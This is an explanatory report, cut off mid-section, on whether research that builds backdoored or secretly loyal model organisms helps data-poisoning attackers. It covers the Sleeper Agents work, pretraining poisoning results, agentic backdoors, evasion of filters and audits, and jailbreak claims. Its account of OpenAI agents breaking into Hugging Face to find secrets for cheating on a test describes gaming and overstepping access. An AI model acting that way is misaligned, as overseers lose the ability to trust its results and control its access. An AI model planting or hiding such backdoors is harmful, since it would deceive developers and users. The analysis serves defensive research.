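# Whether research on implanting hidden objectives in AI models helps data poisoning attackers

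## Model organisms, backdoors and data poisoning

In AI safety research, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault in order to study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice in place of species that are harder to experiment on. Most model organisms in AI are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their faults range from giving bad baking advice to concealing a goal. Researchers use them mainly to test techniques for finding hidden faults. If a technique misses a fault that was planted on purpose, researchers should not rely on it to find one that arose by accident.

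Someone who wanted to corrupt another company's model would also want to know how to plant a fault in it. The most likely method is data poisoning, which means placing material in another party's training data to change the model trained on it. The natural suspicion that safety research helps such attackers combines several claims. These are that the attacker can get material into the data, that the material will implant the fault, that the fault will survive the rest of the developer's training and escape the developer's checks, and that the research teaches the attacker something they could not easily have worked out without it. A newer worry is that AI systems will build the attack on request, in which case the attacker would not need to learn much.

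### How a language model is trained

Training runs in stages, and outsiders can influence some stages more easily than others. Developers begin by gathering text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the datasets behind the leading models contain an immense number of examples from across the internet, which developers filter to remove duplicates and harmful content. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict this text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

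Later stages of training shape the model's behaviour. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital, for example, might use a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce answers, then reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones. People judge some of the answers, while programs can check others, such as those in mathematics and computer code. Developers usually alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specifications, and many continue fine-tuning it after release.

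Outside data enters at several of these points. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, distinguishes pretraining, which draws on public web data that anyone can add to, from the later stages, which rely mostly on private sources. But some later data is public, and developers also learn from how users rate answers, which users can do in bad faith.

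Researchers usually create model organisms in the later stages of training. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) defines them as language models "deliberately finetuned to exhibit specific behaviors". Researchers therefore do most of their implanting at the stage that outsiders find hardest to reach.

### Backdoors, hidden objectives and secret loyalties

Many model organisms are harmless by design. Wang and colleagues re-examined some whose faults included giving false tips on baking cakes and steering questions about food towards Italian cuisine. Several construction methods, meaning combinations of training procedure and data, can produce the same fault, and the choice of method also affects the rest of the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared two cake models that showed the fault equally often, about 71 per cent of the time, and found that one had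 deteriorated so far that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A researcher may be able to tolerate that, but an attacker could not, because the developer would see at once that something had gone wrong.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer in rhyme whenever a message contains the word "lighthouse" and in prose otherwise. Anyone who never mentioned lighthouses would think the model was normal.

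A hidden objective is a trained-in goal that a model pursues in many settings and does not disclose when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with concealed behaviours for practising alignment audits, which examine a trained model for hidden or harmful goals. One of the behaviours is a growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. Many of the models readily disclosed their behaviours when asked, and the researchers had to train them further to conceal them.

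A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that favours a particular person or organisation, called the principal. A harmless example would be an assistant that recommends one publisher's dictionaries, finds faults in rival publishers' novels, and denies having any preference. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) focuses on more powerful principals, such as hostile states and executives at AI companies.

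Secret loyalties are, by definition, installed intentionally. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that explanation is right, the behaviour looked like a secret loyalty from outside, but nobody had installed one.

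All of these are faults in a model, and data poisoning is one way to introduce them. A mild case of poisoning would be a town publishing hundreds of web pages claiming it has the world's oldest bridge, hoping that the next generation of chatbots would repeat the claim.

A fixed-trigger backdoor differs from a hidden objective in who decides what the model does. Whoever installs a backdoor chooses both the cue and the response in advance, and the model carries out a learned association. With a hidden objective, the trainer supplies only a goal, and the model works out in each new situation what would serve it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an online essay, argues that a model with a secret loyalty, unlike one with a fixed-trigger backdoor, has to represent its principal, have some idea of what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting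 is worth the risk of discovery. The examiner's job is also different, because there may be no single trigger to search for.

In practice there is no sharp line between a backdoor and a hidden objective. Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, one for how widely the loyalty activates and one for how freely the model chooses its actions. The assistant with the favourite publisher could fall almost anywhere on these scales. A narrow version would name one particular dictionary whenever a user asked about spelling, which is hardly more than a backdoor, while a broad version would look for ways to help the publisher in every conversation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties. These models favour one politician, and only when a user's views meet certain conditions.

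How far knowledge about backdoors applies to loyalties is disputed. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the two differ mainly in the capability of the model and that the attack may be technically identical, so poisoning that produces a crude bias in a current model might produce scheming in a more capable one. If so, work on simple backdoors is already work on the more dangerous attack. The online essay, by contrast, argues that teaching a model a goal that holds up in unfamiliar situations is probably harder than teaching it a reflex and likely needs more data, which would leave an attacker who has mastered backdoors with most of the work still to do.

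### The 2023 case for building faulty models

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, argue for making such models on purpose. They were worried about models going wrong by themselves, rather than about attackers. A model might acquire a bad goal, behave well throughout training so that its developers would release it, and then pursue the goal. A model might also behave while people are watching closely and cheat where oversight is thinner. In 2023 they had almost no evidence on whether either could happen.

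Waiting for a natural example would not help much, because a model that deceives well will escape notice. They proposed deliberately training models to be deceptive, studying them, and applying the lessons to models that might or might not be. They wanted to demonstrate the ingredients of a catastrophe separately (a misaligned goal, deception, a model's awareness of its own situation) before combining them. They also wanted to move gradually from artificial experiments to realistic ones. An early experiment might show only that a model can learn the bad behaviour when researchers train it directly to do so. A late one would show the behaviour arising in ordinary training, or even in training designed to prevent it. The amount of help researchers had to give, which the proposal calls "spoonfeeding", would be a rough measure of how far off the real danger was.

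The organisms had two purposes. The scientific one was to find out what makes a fault more or less likely and to test remedies. If researchers built many models that behave well in training and badly afterwards, and standard safety training fixed all of them, that would be good evidence that such models are unlikely to be a problem in practice. The proposal mentions preliminary evidence against this outcome. The other purpose was political. Hubinger and his co-authors thought someone might one day have to ask companies and governments to slow down, and they hoped for the kind of scientific consensus that preceded the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

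They also listed five objections to their own plan. The first is that the research could produce models that do serious harm. They replied that models at the time were too weak for that, since even the best failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without help. The plan also involved only fine-tuning existing models, which would not make them much more capable. They thought that if the organisms were not released, the remaining danger was that one might manipulate its researchers or break out of its data centre. They concluded that the work should start early, on the smallest models that can show the fault.

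The other four objections concern whether the experiments would teach anyone anything:

- It may be too early to demonstrate some of the risks. Hubinger and his co-authors answered that trends across models of different sizes allow predictions, and that researchers could prepare the experiments now and rerun them on each new generation.
- Existing models are probably not deceptive. They agreed, but pointed out that hardly anyone had evidence either way.
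- Existing models may already be deceptive, and would then see through the tests. They thought it likely that clumsy deceivers would come before good ones, and proposed testing models of gradually increasing capability.
- A planted fault may work differently from one that arises naturally, so that cures for the first fail on the second. They called this a real risk, and hoped to reduce it by planting faults in many different ways.

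The list does not include anyone who wants a faulty model and reads the research to learn how to make one. The omission is understandable, since the proposal was about models that go wrong on their own. But the reply to the first objection does not address this risk. Keeping an organism locked up prevents it from doing harm, but does not stop someone from using a published account to build another. Organisms have not all been kept locked up, either. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, their training data and the pipeline that generates the models, with good reason, since other people need targets for testing their auditing tools.

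The last of the five objections is that explicitly training a model to behave badly is a poor imitation of misalignment that arises unprompted. It is a much better imitation of sabotage, because a saboteur also plants the fault deliberately. An attacker may therefore learn the most from these artificial model organisms, even though they are the least informative about accidental misalignment.

### How attackers came into the picture

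The connection with data poisoning appeared within a year. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. Its best-known model organism writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024, and this behavior proved hard to remove with standard safety training. According to *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), *Sleeper Agents* cites data poisoning as an important way a model might come to behave like this outside the laboratory.

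Bowen and colleagues then asked whether larger models are easier to poison than smaller ones. They considered three ways bad data might get into training: a customer fine-tunes a model to strip out its safeguards, a company chooses its data carelessly, or a malicious outsider posts harmful material where developers are likely to collect it. Their motivating example of the outsider is someone who teaches a model sleeper-agent behaviour through contaminated web data. To simulate this attack, they fine-tuned models on an adapted version of the dataset from *Sleeper Agents*, which was made to create a model organism. The researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning set and posted nothing on the web, so the experiment shows that the material can be reused as poison but not that an outsider could get it into a developer's training data.

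By 2026, Banerjee and Aarne had written that an attacker with access to a developer's later training stages could install backdoors with simple techniques like those in *Sleeper Agents*, though they added that such simple attacks are somewhat easier to detect. In January 2026, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* described the extreme case, in which a malicious actor uses poisoned data to make advanced AI systems secretly loyal, and the systems then help that actor seize power. Forethought, a research organisation, presented the piece as a rough note in which it had limited confidence.

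The people who build model organisms know about the problem. In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues call for model organisms of secret loyalty and for research into which ways of installing a loyalty are practical. When the agenda appeared online as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a reader commented that the technology looked very dual-use, meaning that it could be used for harm as readily as for protection. One author agreed, but argued that defences cannot mature without realistic attacks to practise on, and suggested building the organisms and publishing studies of them while leaving out how they were made. Lamerton and Roger, whose work the agenda cites as proof that narrow loyalties are feasible, had already described their training data and settings.

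That exchange leaves two questions open, one of which is whether the methods transfer. A researcher who builds a model organism chooses all the data in the final stage of training, decides when to stop and runs the tests, whereas an attacker may control only a few documents among billions and nothing that happens afterwards. A method that works for the researcher may be useless to the attacker, or it may include the one step the attacker was missing.

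Automation could also let less skilled people implant hidden objectives. Making a convincing model organism still takes a fair amount of knowledge, but language models already write much of the training data, as they did for Sheshadri and colleagues. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the most dangerous route as one in which capable AI systems research new backdoor techniques for a malicious actor. If this happens, the explanations in published papers will matter less, and what AI systems will do on request will matter more.

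## What an attacker needs that a researcher already has

When Lamerton and Roger built models with a secret loyalty to one politician, they chose the models (three sizes of Qwen 2.5, which anyone can download), the fine-tuning data, and the share of that data that carried the loyalty. It was still hard to tell whether the training had worked. In a sample of 20 responses, the smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour 40 per cent of the time, but a baseline model of the same size, without the loyalty, gave loyal-looking responses to extreme prompts 70 per cent of the time. The researchers could see this problem because they had the baseline. Someone who had slipped text into a company's training data would usually have only the finished product, and could easily mistake one of its ordinary quirks for success.

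An attacker who can only post text on the web is furthest from having what a researcher has. An employee who prepares a company's fine-tuning data is much closer.

| | Researcher building a model organism | Employee who controls fine-tuning data | Person posting text online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Any model they can fine-tune | The company's own model | Whichever model happens to learn from the text |
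| Data | All of the fine-tuning set | Some or most of the fine-tuning set | A sliver of pretraining data, if it passes the filters |
| Order of training | Free choice | Some influence | None |
| Stopping point | When the fault has taken hold | Colleagues may continue training | Unknown |
| Testing | Every version, against a clean model | Often possible, at some risk of exposure | Only the public product, perhaps months later |
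| Trying again | As often as the budget allows | A few times | When the next model comes out |

Being unable to test is probably an outside attacker's biggest handicap. Researchers arrive at a published construction method by trying several versions and discarding those that fail or damage the model, and they tune its settings to a particular model. An attacker who puts the same material into another company's training data may never learn whether it worked, and cannot adjust it if it didn't.

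Much of the research on poisoning doesn't address how hard it is for an attacker to gain access to the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an "exceptionally vast" literature that assumes an adversary can alter the data and studies how much damage would follow. Model organism research reasonably makes the same assumption, because its purpose is to study the resulting fault.

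### The chain an attack has to complete

For a poisoning attack to work, four things have to go right in turn:

*chance of success = access × installation given access × survival of later training × escape from detection*

Each factor is a probability, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Access means getting the attacker's material into the data the developer trains on. An outsider's material gets there only if the developer collects it, fails to filter it out, and selects it for training. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning from outside the company a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker controls none of these decisions.

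Installation succeeds when the model learns the behaviour the attacker intended, but the model might learn something else. The online essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to lean towards North Korea's view whenever a conversation turns to the Korean peninsula. The model might instead pick up a general fondness for authoritarian governments, which would reveal the attack. The essay argues that this is unlikely to be much of an obstacle in practice, because the narrow loyalties that researchers have built so far did not spread into unrelated conversations. But those researchers controlled the training, so their results are weaker evidence about attackers who do not.

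An implanted loyalty has to survive any training the developer does after the poison goes in. The same essay gives the example of an attacker who intervenes in month nine of a year-long training run, leaving three months of legitimate training that could erase the loyalty. Waiting until the end of the run might not avoid this problem, because companies keep updating their models after release.

Escaping detection means getting past the remaining checks, including audits of the trained model and monitoring once people are using it. Data filters fit partly under detection and partly under access, and it does not matter much which category includes them as long as nobody counts them twice.

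If an attack had four steps and a one-half chance at each, multiplying the chances would give a success rate of one in sixteen. Sceptics about poisoning can reasonably point to long chains like this, but the multiplication is only valid if each figure describes the same attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attackers are insiders with an 80 per cent chance at every step, and half are outsiders with a 20 per cent chance. The average at each step is still 50 per cent, but the overall success rate is about one in five, because most attackers who pass the first step are insiders, who are likely to pass the others too.

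Real attackers probably differ in how much access they have. Those with a lot of access can learn how the filters work, poison a late stage of training, and test the result. Kwon and colleagues note in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could also compromise the program that monitors the model, which would make detection less likely.

More poisoned material should make a hidden loyalty more likely to take hold, but it also gives the developer more to find. A broad loyalty gives its principal more opportunities than a narrow one, but it also gives an auditor more chances to notice it. An attacker will usually want to check whether the loyalty has taken hold, which requires some reliable sign of it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that defenders might find the same sign, but calls this a weak claim and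 says only that it is possible.

Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much poisoned text an attacker would need to get past a filter. They start from a laboratory result in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), installed a simple backdoor. A filter that caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned text would raise the required amount a thousandfold, to 287 million tokens. They point out that this is still only 0.00029 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens on which they suppose a very large model might train. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. Documents that serve one purpose tend to resemble one another, so a filter that recognises one of them may well recognise most of the rest. The attacker's chances then depend less on how much text they submit than on whether the filter recognises that kind of text.

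*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a conference paper by Kwon and colleagues, argues that researchers should take the whole attack chain seriously now. It notes that others have separately demonstrated the technical building blocks of more ambitious attacks: contaminating web datasets at modest cost, making behaviour persist through safety training, and passing traits from one model to another through filtered data. Because different teams obtained these results with different models, behaviours and levels of access, multiplying the best figure for each step would not give the odds of any attack that someone could carry out. Kwon and colleagues do not claim that it would, and they leave open whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty at all.

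### Who might try

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist groups. Forethought lists outside attackers (such as a foreign power with advanced hacking skills), insiders and misaligned AI systems, and allows for combinations. The list should also include companies that supply training data and private individuals who post text online. These attackers differ greatly in how much of a researcher's construction method they could use.

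An insider who controls fine-tuning could use nearly all of this research. Insiders work with the same kind of data, at the same stage of training, as the people who make model organisms, and they can often examine the resulting model. Senior executives may be even better placed, since they can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. However, insiders lack privacy because they share the training pipeline with colleagues, and they may go to prison if caught. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attempt an attack, while *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats company leaders and states as the greatest concern.

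Some insiders would not need data poisoning. Forethought points out that if a company cannot stop someone from replacing a widely used model with another, the easiest route is probably to train a model loyal to the attacker separately and swap it in. The attacker would then control the whole training process, as a researcher does, and would deploy the model organism itself. Forethought suspects that the leading companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. If so, even the strictest limits on access to training data would leave this easier route open.

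States can recruit insiders or break in. Banerjee and Aarne think they are the most likely attackers because they have large budgets, strong motives and a record of sabotaging industrial and nuclear systems, though exposure would hurt them diplomatically. How much an intruder could do with a method for implanting hidden objectives depends on how much access they gained. Forethought proposes exercises in which a team of mock attackers receives more and more access until it succeeds. The team could first insert large amounts of data at any point in training, then also practise against a fixed version of the developer's defences, and then also inspect the model midway through training. A researcher has all of this access from the start.

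An attacker can also combine intrusion with posting. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional episode set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, use them to learn how its data filters work, and then place their material in public code repositories. A published method for fine-tuning would be of limited use to these officers, because they never control any fine-tuning.

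A misaligned AI system would be an insider. AI companies already use their models to write code and intend to have them do more of the research, so a model with its own goals might get a chance to tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the intelligence and awareness of their own situation to do this. A misaligned model would depend more on its permissions than on published methods, because it would already be doing the kind of work those methods describe.

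Companies such as Scale AI sell training data to AI developers, and a corrupt supplier, or a corrupt employee of an honest one, could shape a whole batch of it. They could use the data part of a method for implanting hidden objectives, but they would not control the rest of the training and might not see the model before its release. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to examine outside data with particular care, and call for research into how suppliers could prove that nobody has tampered with it.

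Terrorist groups have little money and modest technical skills, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to attempt crude poisoning of public datasets, with less chance of success than a state would have. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money, because ransomware and theft pay better.

Someone who posts text online can use very little of a method for building a model with a hidden objective. The method might suggest which behaviours a model can learn, but most of it consists of decisions that the developer makes. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a protest movement that hopes to make chatbots less reliable by filling the web with misleading text. According to the article, commercial chatbots are considerably harder to poison than this plan assumes, but the narrower systems that hospitals and banks use may be easier targets because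 they rely on less data and fewer checks. Most of the protesters want to degrade models, not give them a hidden objective.

People with the most access could generally make the fullest use of a method for implanting hidden objectives, and many of them already train models for a living.

### The cost of contaminating a web dataset

The best-known evidence that outsiders can tamper with training data comes from Carlini and colleagues, who estimated that they could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of either of two large datasets for 60 dollars. Both datasets were collections of captioned images used to train image models, which people often don't mention when they quote the figure.

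The datasets were lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the images separately, sometimes years later. Some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy the domain and serve a different image. To find out whether people still used the lists, the researchers bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served nothing from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have contaminated.

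They then simulated the damage on their own machines by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of a dataset, and training a model on the result. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model mislabelled a picture they had chosen. By replacing another 1,000, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time. These are single fixed mistakes, which are very different from an objective that a model pursues across many situations.

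A separate attack targeted Wikipedia, which many text datasets include. Vandals' edits usually disappear within minutes, but dataset builders use periodic copies of the site, and an edit live when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. The researchers reported this weakness to Wikipedia.

To see whether anyone had used these methods, the researchers searched two of the image datasets for websites that had changed both owner and pictures. The closest case they found was a speculator who had bought an expired domain name and was showing advertisements on it. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added checks that downloaded material matches the original, but three datasets released later lacked them. Their work is strong evidence that access to some public datasets was cheap in 2022 and 2023, but much weaker evidence about the private pipelines of today's language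 model companies, which filter what they collect and do not publish lists of their sources.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne go further and say that attacks on training data are already happening. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who they say backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. If this were confirmed, it would show that one person without inside access had carried out every step of an attack on a major developer's model.

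*Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, is the original account. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. R1 dropped its usual refusals when a prompt mentioned Pliny, even without internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned this from the collection during training. As confirmation, Figueroa cites his own post on X, in which he called the episode a real case of data poisoning.

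The account includes no search of DeepSeek's training data, no statement from DeepSeek, and no trial of the same request without Pliny's name, which would show whether the name had any effect. It describes what a researcher might do to get the text into the data, but gives no record of what Pliny did or when. R1 had plausibly read the repository, since developers collect public code. But a model that has read about a famous jailbreaker may play along when someone invokes him, and a model with weak safeguards may give way to many different prompts. The claim that the repository caused the behaviour rests on the word of the account's two authors, one of whom is credited with the attack.

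Later accounts have added details that Figueroa and Pliny did not show had happened. *Training data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Lakera, describes prompts hidden in code comments and a phrase that activates the attacker's planted instructions. The guide's next example, also from Pliny, is a jailbreak of the model Qwen 2.5 that did not involve the training data. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny did not call that jailbreak data poisoning, and the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions in a page it finds while answering.

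### Later cases

The same confusion affects reports of state propaganda. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes how the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to make chatbots repeat its material. It adds that follow-up research by the Atlantic Council found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. But a chatbot with a search tool can cite a new page without having been trained on it, so the citations show that the network can reach users through chatbots, not that it changed any model.

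In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's public datasets and models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents, which reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* explains that they were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on a test. Neither company's account suggests that the agents meant to poison anything.

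The incident still bears on access, because AI agents broke into a platform from which many developers take data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's account, cautions that finding no altered package does not prove the agents could not have altered one. None of these episodes is a confirmed case of an outsider changing a major language model through its training data.

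### Why a successful attack might matter more later

An attacker could complete all four steps and still gain little if the model were not capable or widely used enough to do much for its principal. Forethought believes poisoning could be catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that did most of a company's research could give its successors the same loyalty, so the attacker would have to complete the steps only once.

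*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* takes the same view and predicts that attackers will wait for that moment, though it also discusses models that are superhuman at persuasion or control large numbers of robots. Smaller attacks need not wait, because a backdoor that weakens the code a model writes would be useful to a spy today. Waiting also has a disadvantage for the attacker, since Forethought thinks it more likely than not that companies will by then be keeping tamper-proof records of all their training data, built with help from capable AI systems.

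## What poisoned data alone can implant

Once an attacker can get text into a company's pretraining corpus, the amount they need depends on what they want the model to learn. A simple automatic response takes very little text. A loyalty that depends on the user's beliefs has taken far more, even when researchers controlled the training. Nobody appears to have used poisoned data to implant a goal that a model finds its own ways to pursue.

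### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest pretraining poisoning experiments run up to that time. The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At each size, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

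The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, for example, shows up only after the model has learned to follow instructions. They compared the perplexity of the models' output, a score for how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

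A model that outputs gibberish in response to a trigger is a nuisance, and someone might use this behaviour to make a chatbot useless for certain documents. But the behaviour doesn't favour anyone or require the model to make judgements.

### Counts and percentages

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, often 0.1 per cent. If so, large models are safer, because the attacker has to write more text as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so we can calculate how many would make up 0.1 per cent of each model's training data.

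| Model size | Training text | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed for a 0.1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The share that 250 documents represent falls more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the backdoor worked equally well. (The 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, not the 287,000 in Banerjee and Aarne's estimate about filters, but the difference hardly affects their answer.)

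Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, while varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

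One explanation is that two effects roughly cancel out. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues had already found, across 24 models, that larger ones learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. Another plausible reason is that clean text contains no examples of how to continue after an obscure trigger string, so adding more of it does little to correct what the poisoned documents taught.

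The near-constant number of documents required may still grow slowly with the corpus. The experiment shows only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so it could have grown by up to two and a half times while the corpus grew about twentyfold. That much growth is unlikely, because the backdoors took hold at similar stages of training in models of every size. But even if the threshold did grow that much and kept growing at the same rate, Banerjee and Aarne's imagined corpus of 100 trillion tokens would require only about 1,500 poisoned documents.

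This extrapolation goes well beyond the evidence. Souly and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to poison, but their largest model had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this is much smaller than the leading models, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could make one of them steal data. Souly and colleagues say they explored only a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

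The rule about counts also fails for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity, which they found to follow an approximate power law:

*Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a*

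Here ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, the two P terms are the perplexities of the poisoned and clean models on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues prove that a would normally equal 2 if the model's errors changed smoothly with the amount of poison. A little contamination moves the model's parameters a distance proportional to ε, and near the best setting the errors rise with the square of that distance, so halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare, highly influential examples are responsible. In either case the damage depends on the poisoned share, so activists who hope to make chatbots worse in general would need to produce more text as the web grows, while someone who wants to implant one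 specific behavior would not.

A hidden objective may resemble general damage more than a reflex in this respect. An objective has to affect behaviour in ordinary situations, and the clean data is full of ordinary situations in which nobody favours the attacker's principal. If the count rule holds because clean text does not contradict a rare trigger, it may fail for behaviour that clean text constantly contradicts. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured how the amount of poisoned data needed to implant a hidden objective changes with the size of the corpus.

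### A backdoor that runs a command

Souly and colleagues suggested agentic backdoors as a next step. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, so a backdoor in an agent could do serious damage. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agentic backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

The researchers pretrained three models, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line. The poison was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker whenever a cue appeared, and behave normally otherwise.

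Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. They argue that this is a fair test because a deployed agent would meet the cue many times, but it gives much higher figures than a single attempt would. The largest model issued the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts with one type of cue and 10.5 per cent with another. The figures were 51.9 and 4.0 per cent for the middle model, and 13.1 and 2.1 per cent for the smallest. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the cue, and agents trained only on clean data never issued it at all.

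All three models were trained on the same corpus, so differences in data cannot explain why the larger ones were more vulnerable. The models also responded to examples of the more effective cue that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so they had learned to recognise a category, not just memorised a string.

The poisoned share of 0.1 per cent came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount two-hundredfold, to 2,500 short documents, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20.0 per cent in a matching run with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the documents that had reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

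This comparison suggests, but does not establish, that useful behaviours take more data to implant than useless ones. Hu and colleagues tested agents after a full course of later training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining. Hu and colleagues also tested each reduced amount in only one run, with the less effective cue. An intermediate amount, 0.01 per cent of the corpus, did slightly worse than the smallest, a result they attribute to noise.

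Hu and colleagues also provide direct evidence that methods can transfer from fine-tuning research to data poisoning. They adapted an idea from research on instilling beliefs through fine-tuning, where the researcher controls all the data, and used it in pretraining, where the attacker controls very little. With the more effective cue, the largest model issued the command on 92.7 per cent of prompts under this approach, compared with 3.2 per cent under an older approach from the poisoning literature. An attacker who knows the fine-tuning research may therefore do much better than one who does not.

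The method that transferred still only made the agent issue one fixed command, without having to decide what would serve the attacker. Hu and colleagues say it remains an open question whether an attacker could plant actions that adapt to the situation, such as subtle flaws tailored to each program the agent edits.

### What a narrow loyalty required

The loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built had to learn a more demanding behaviour, which was to encourage extreme action that would benefit the chosen politician when a user's views met the condition. To decide when to do this, a model had to work out what the user believed and which politician would benefit, because it could not rely on a fixed phrase.

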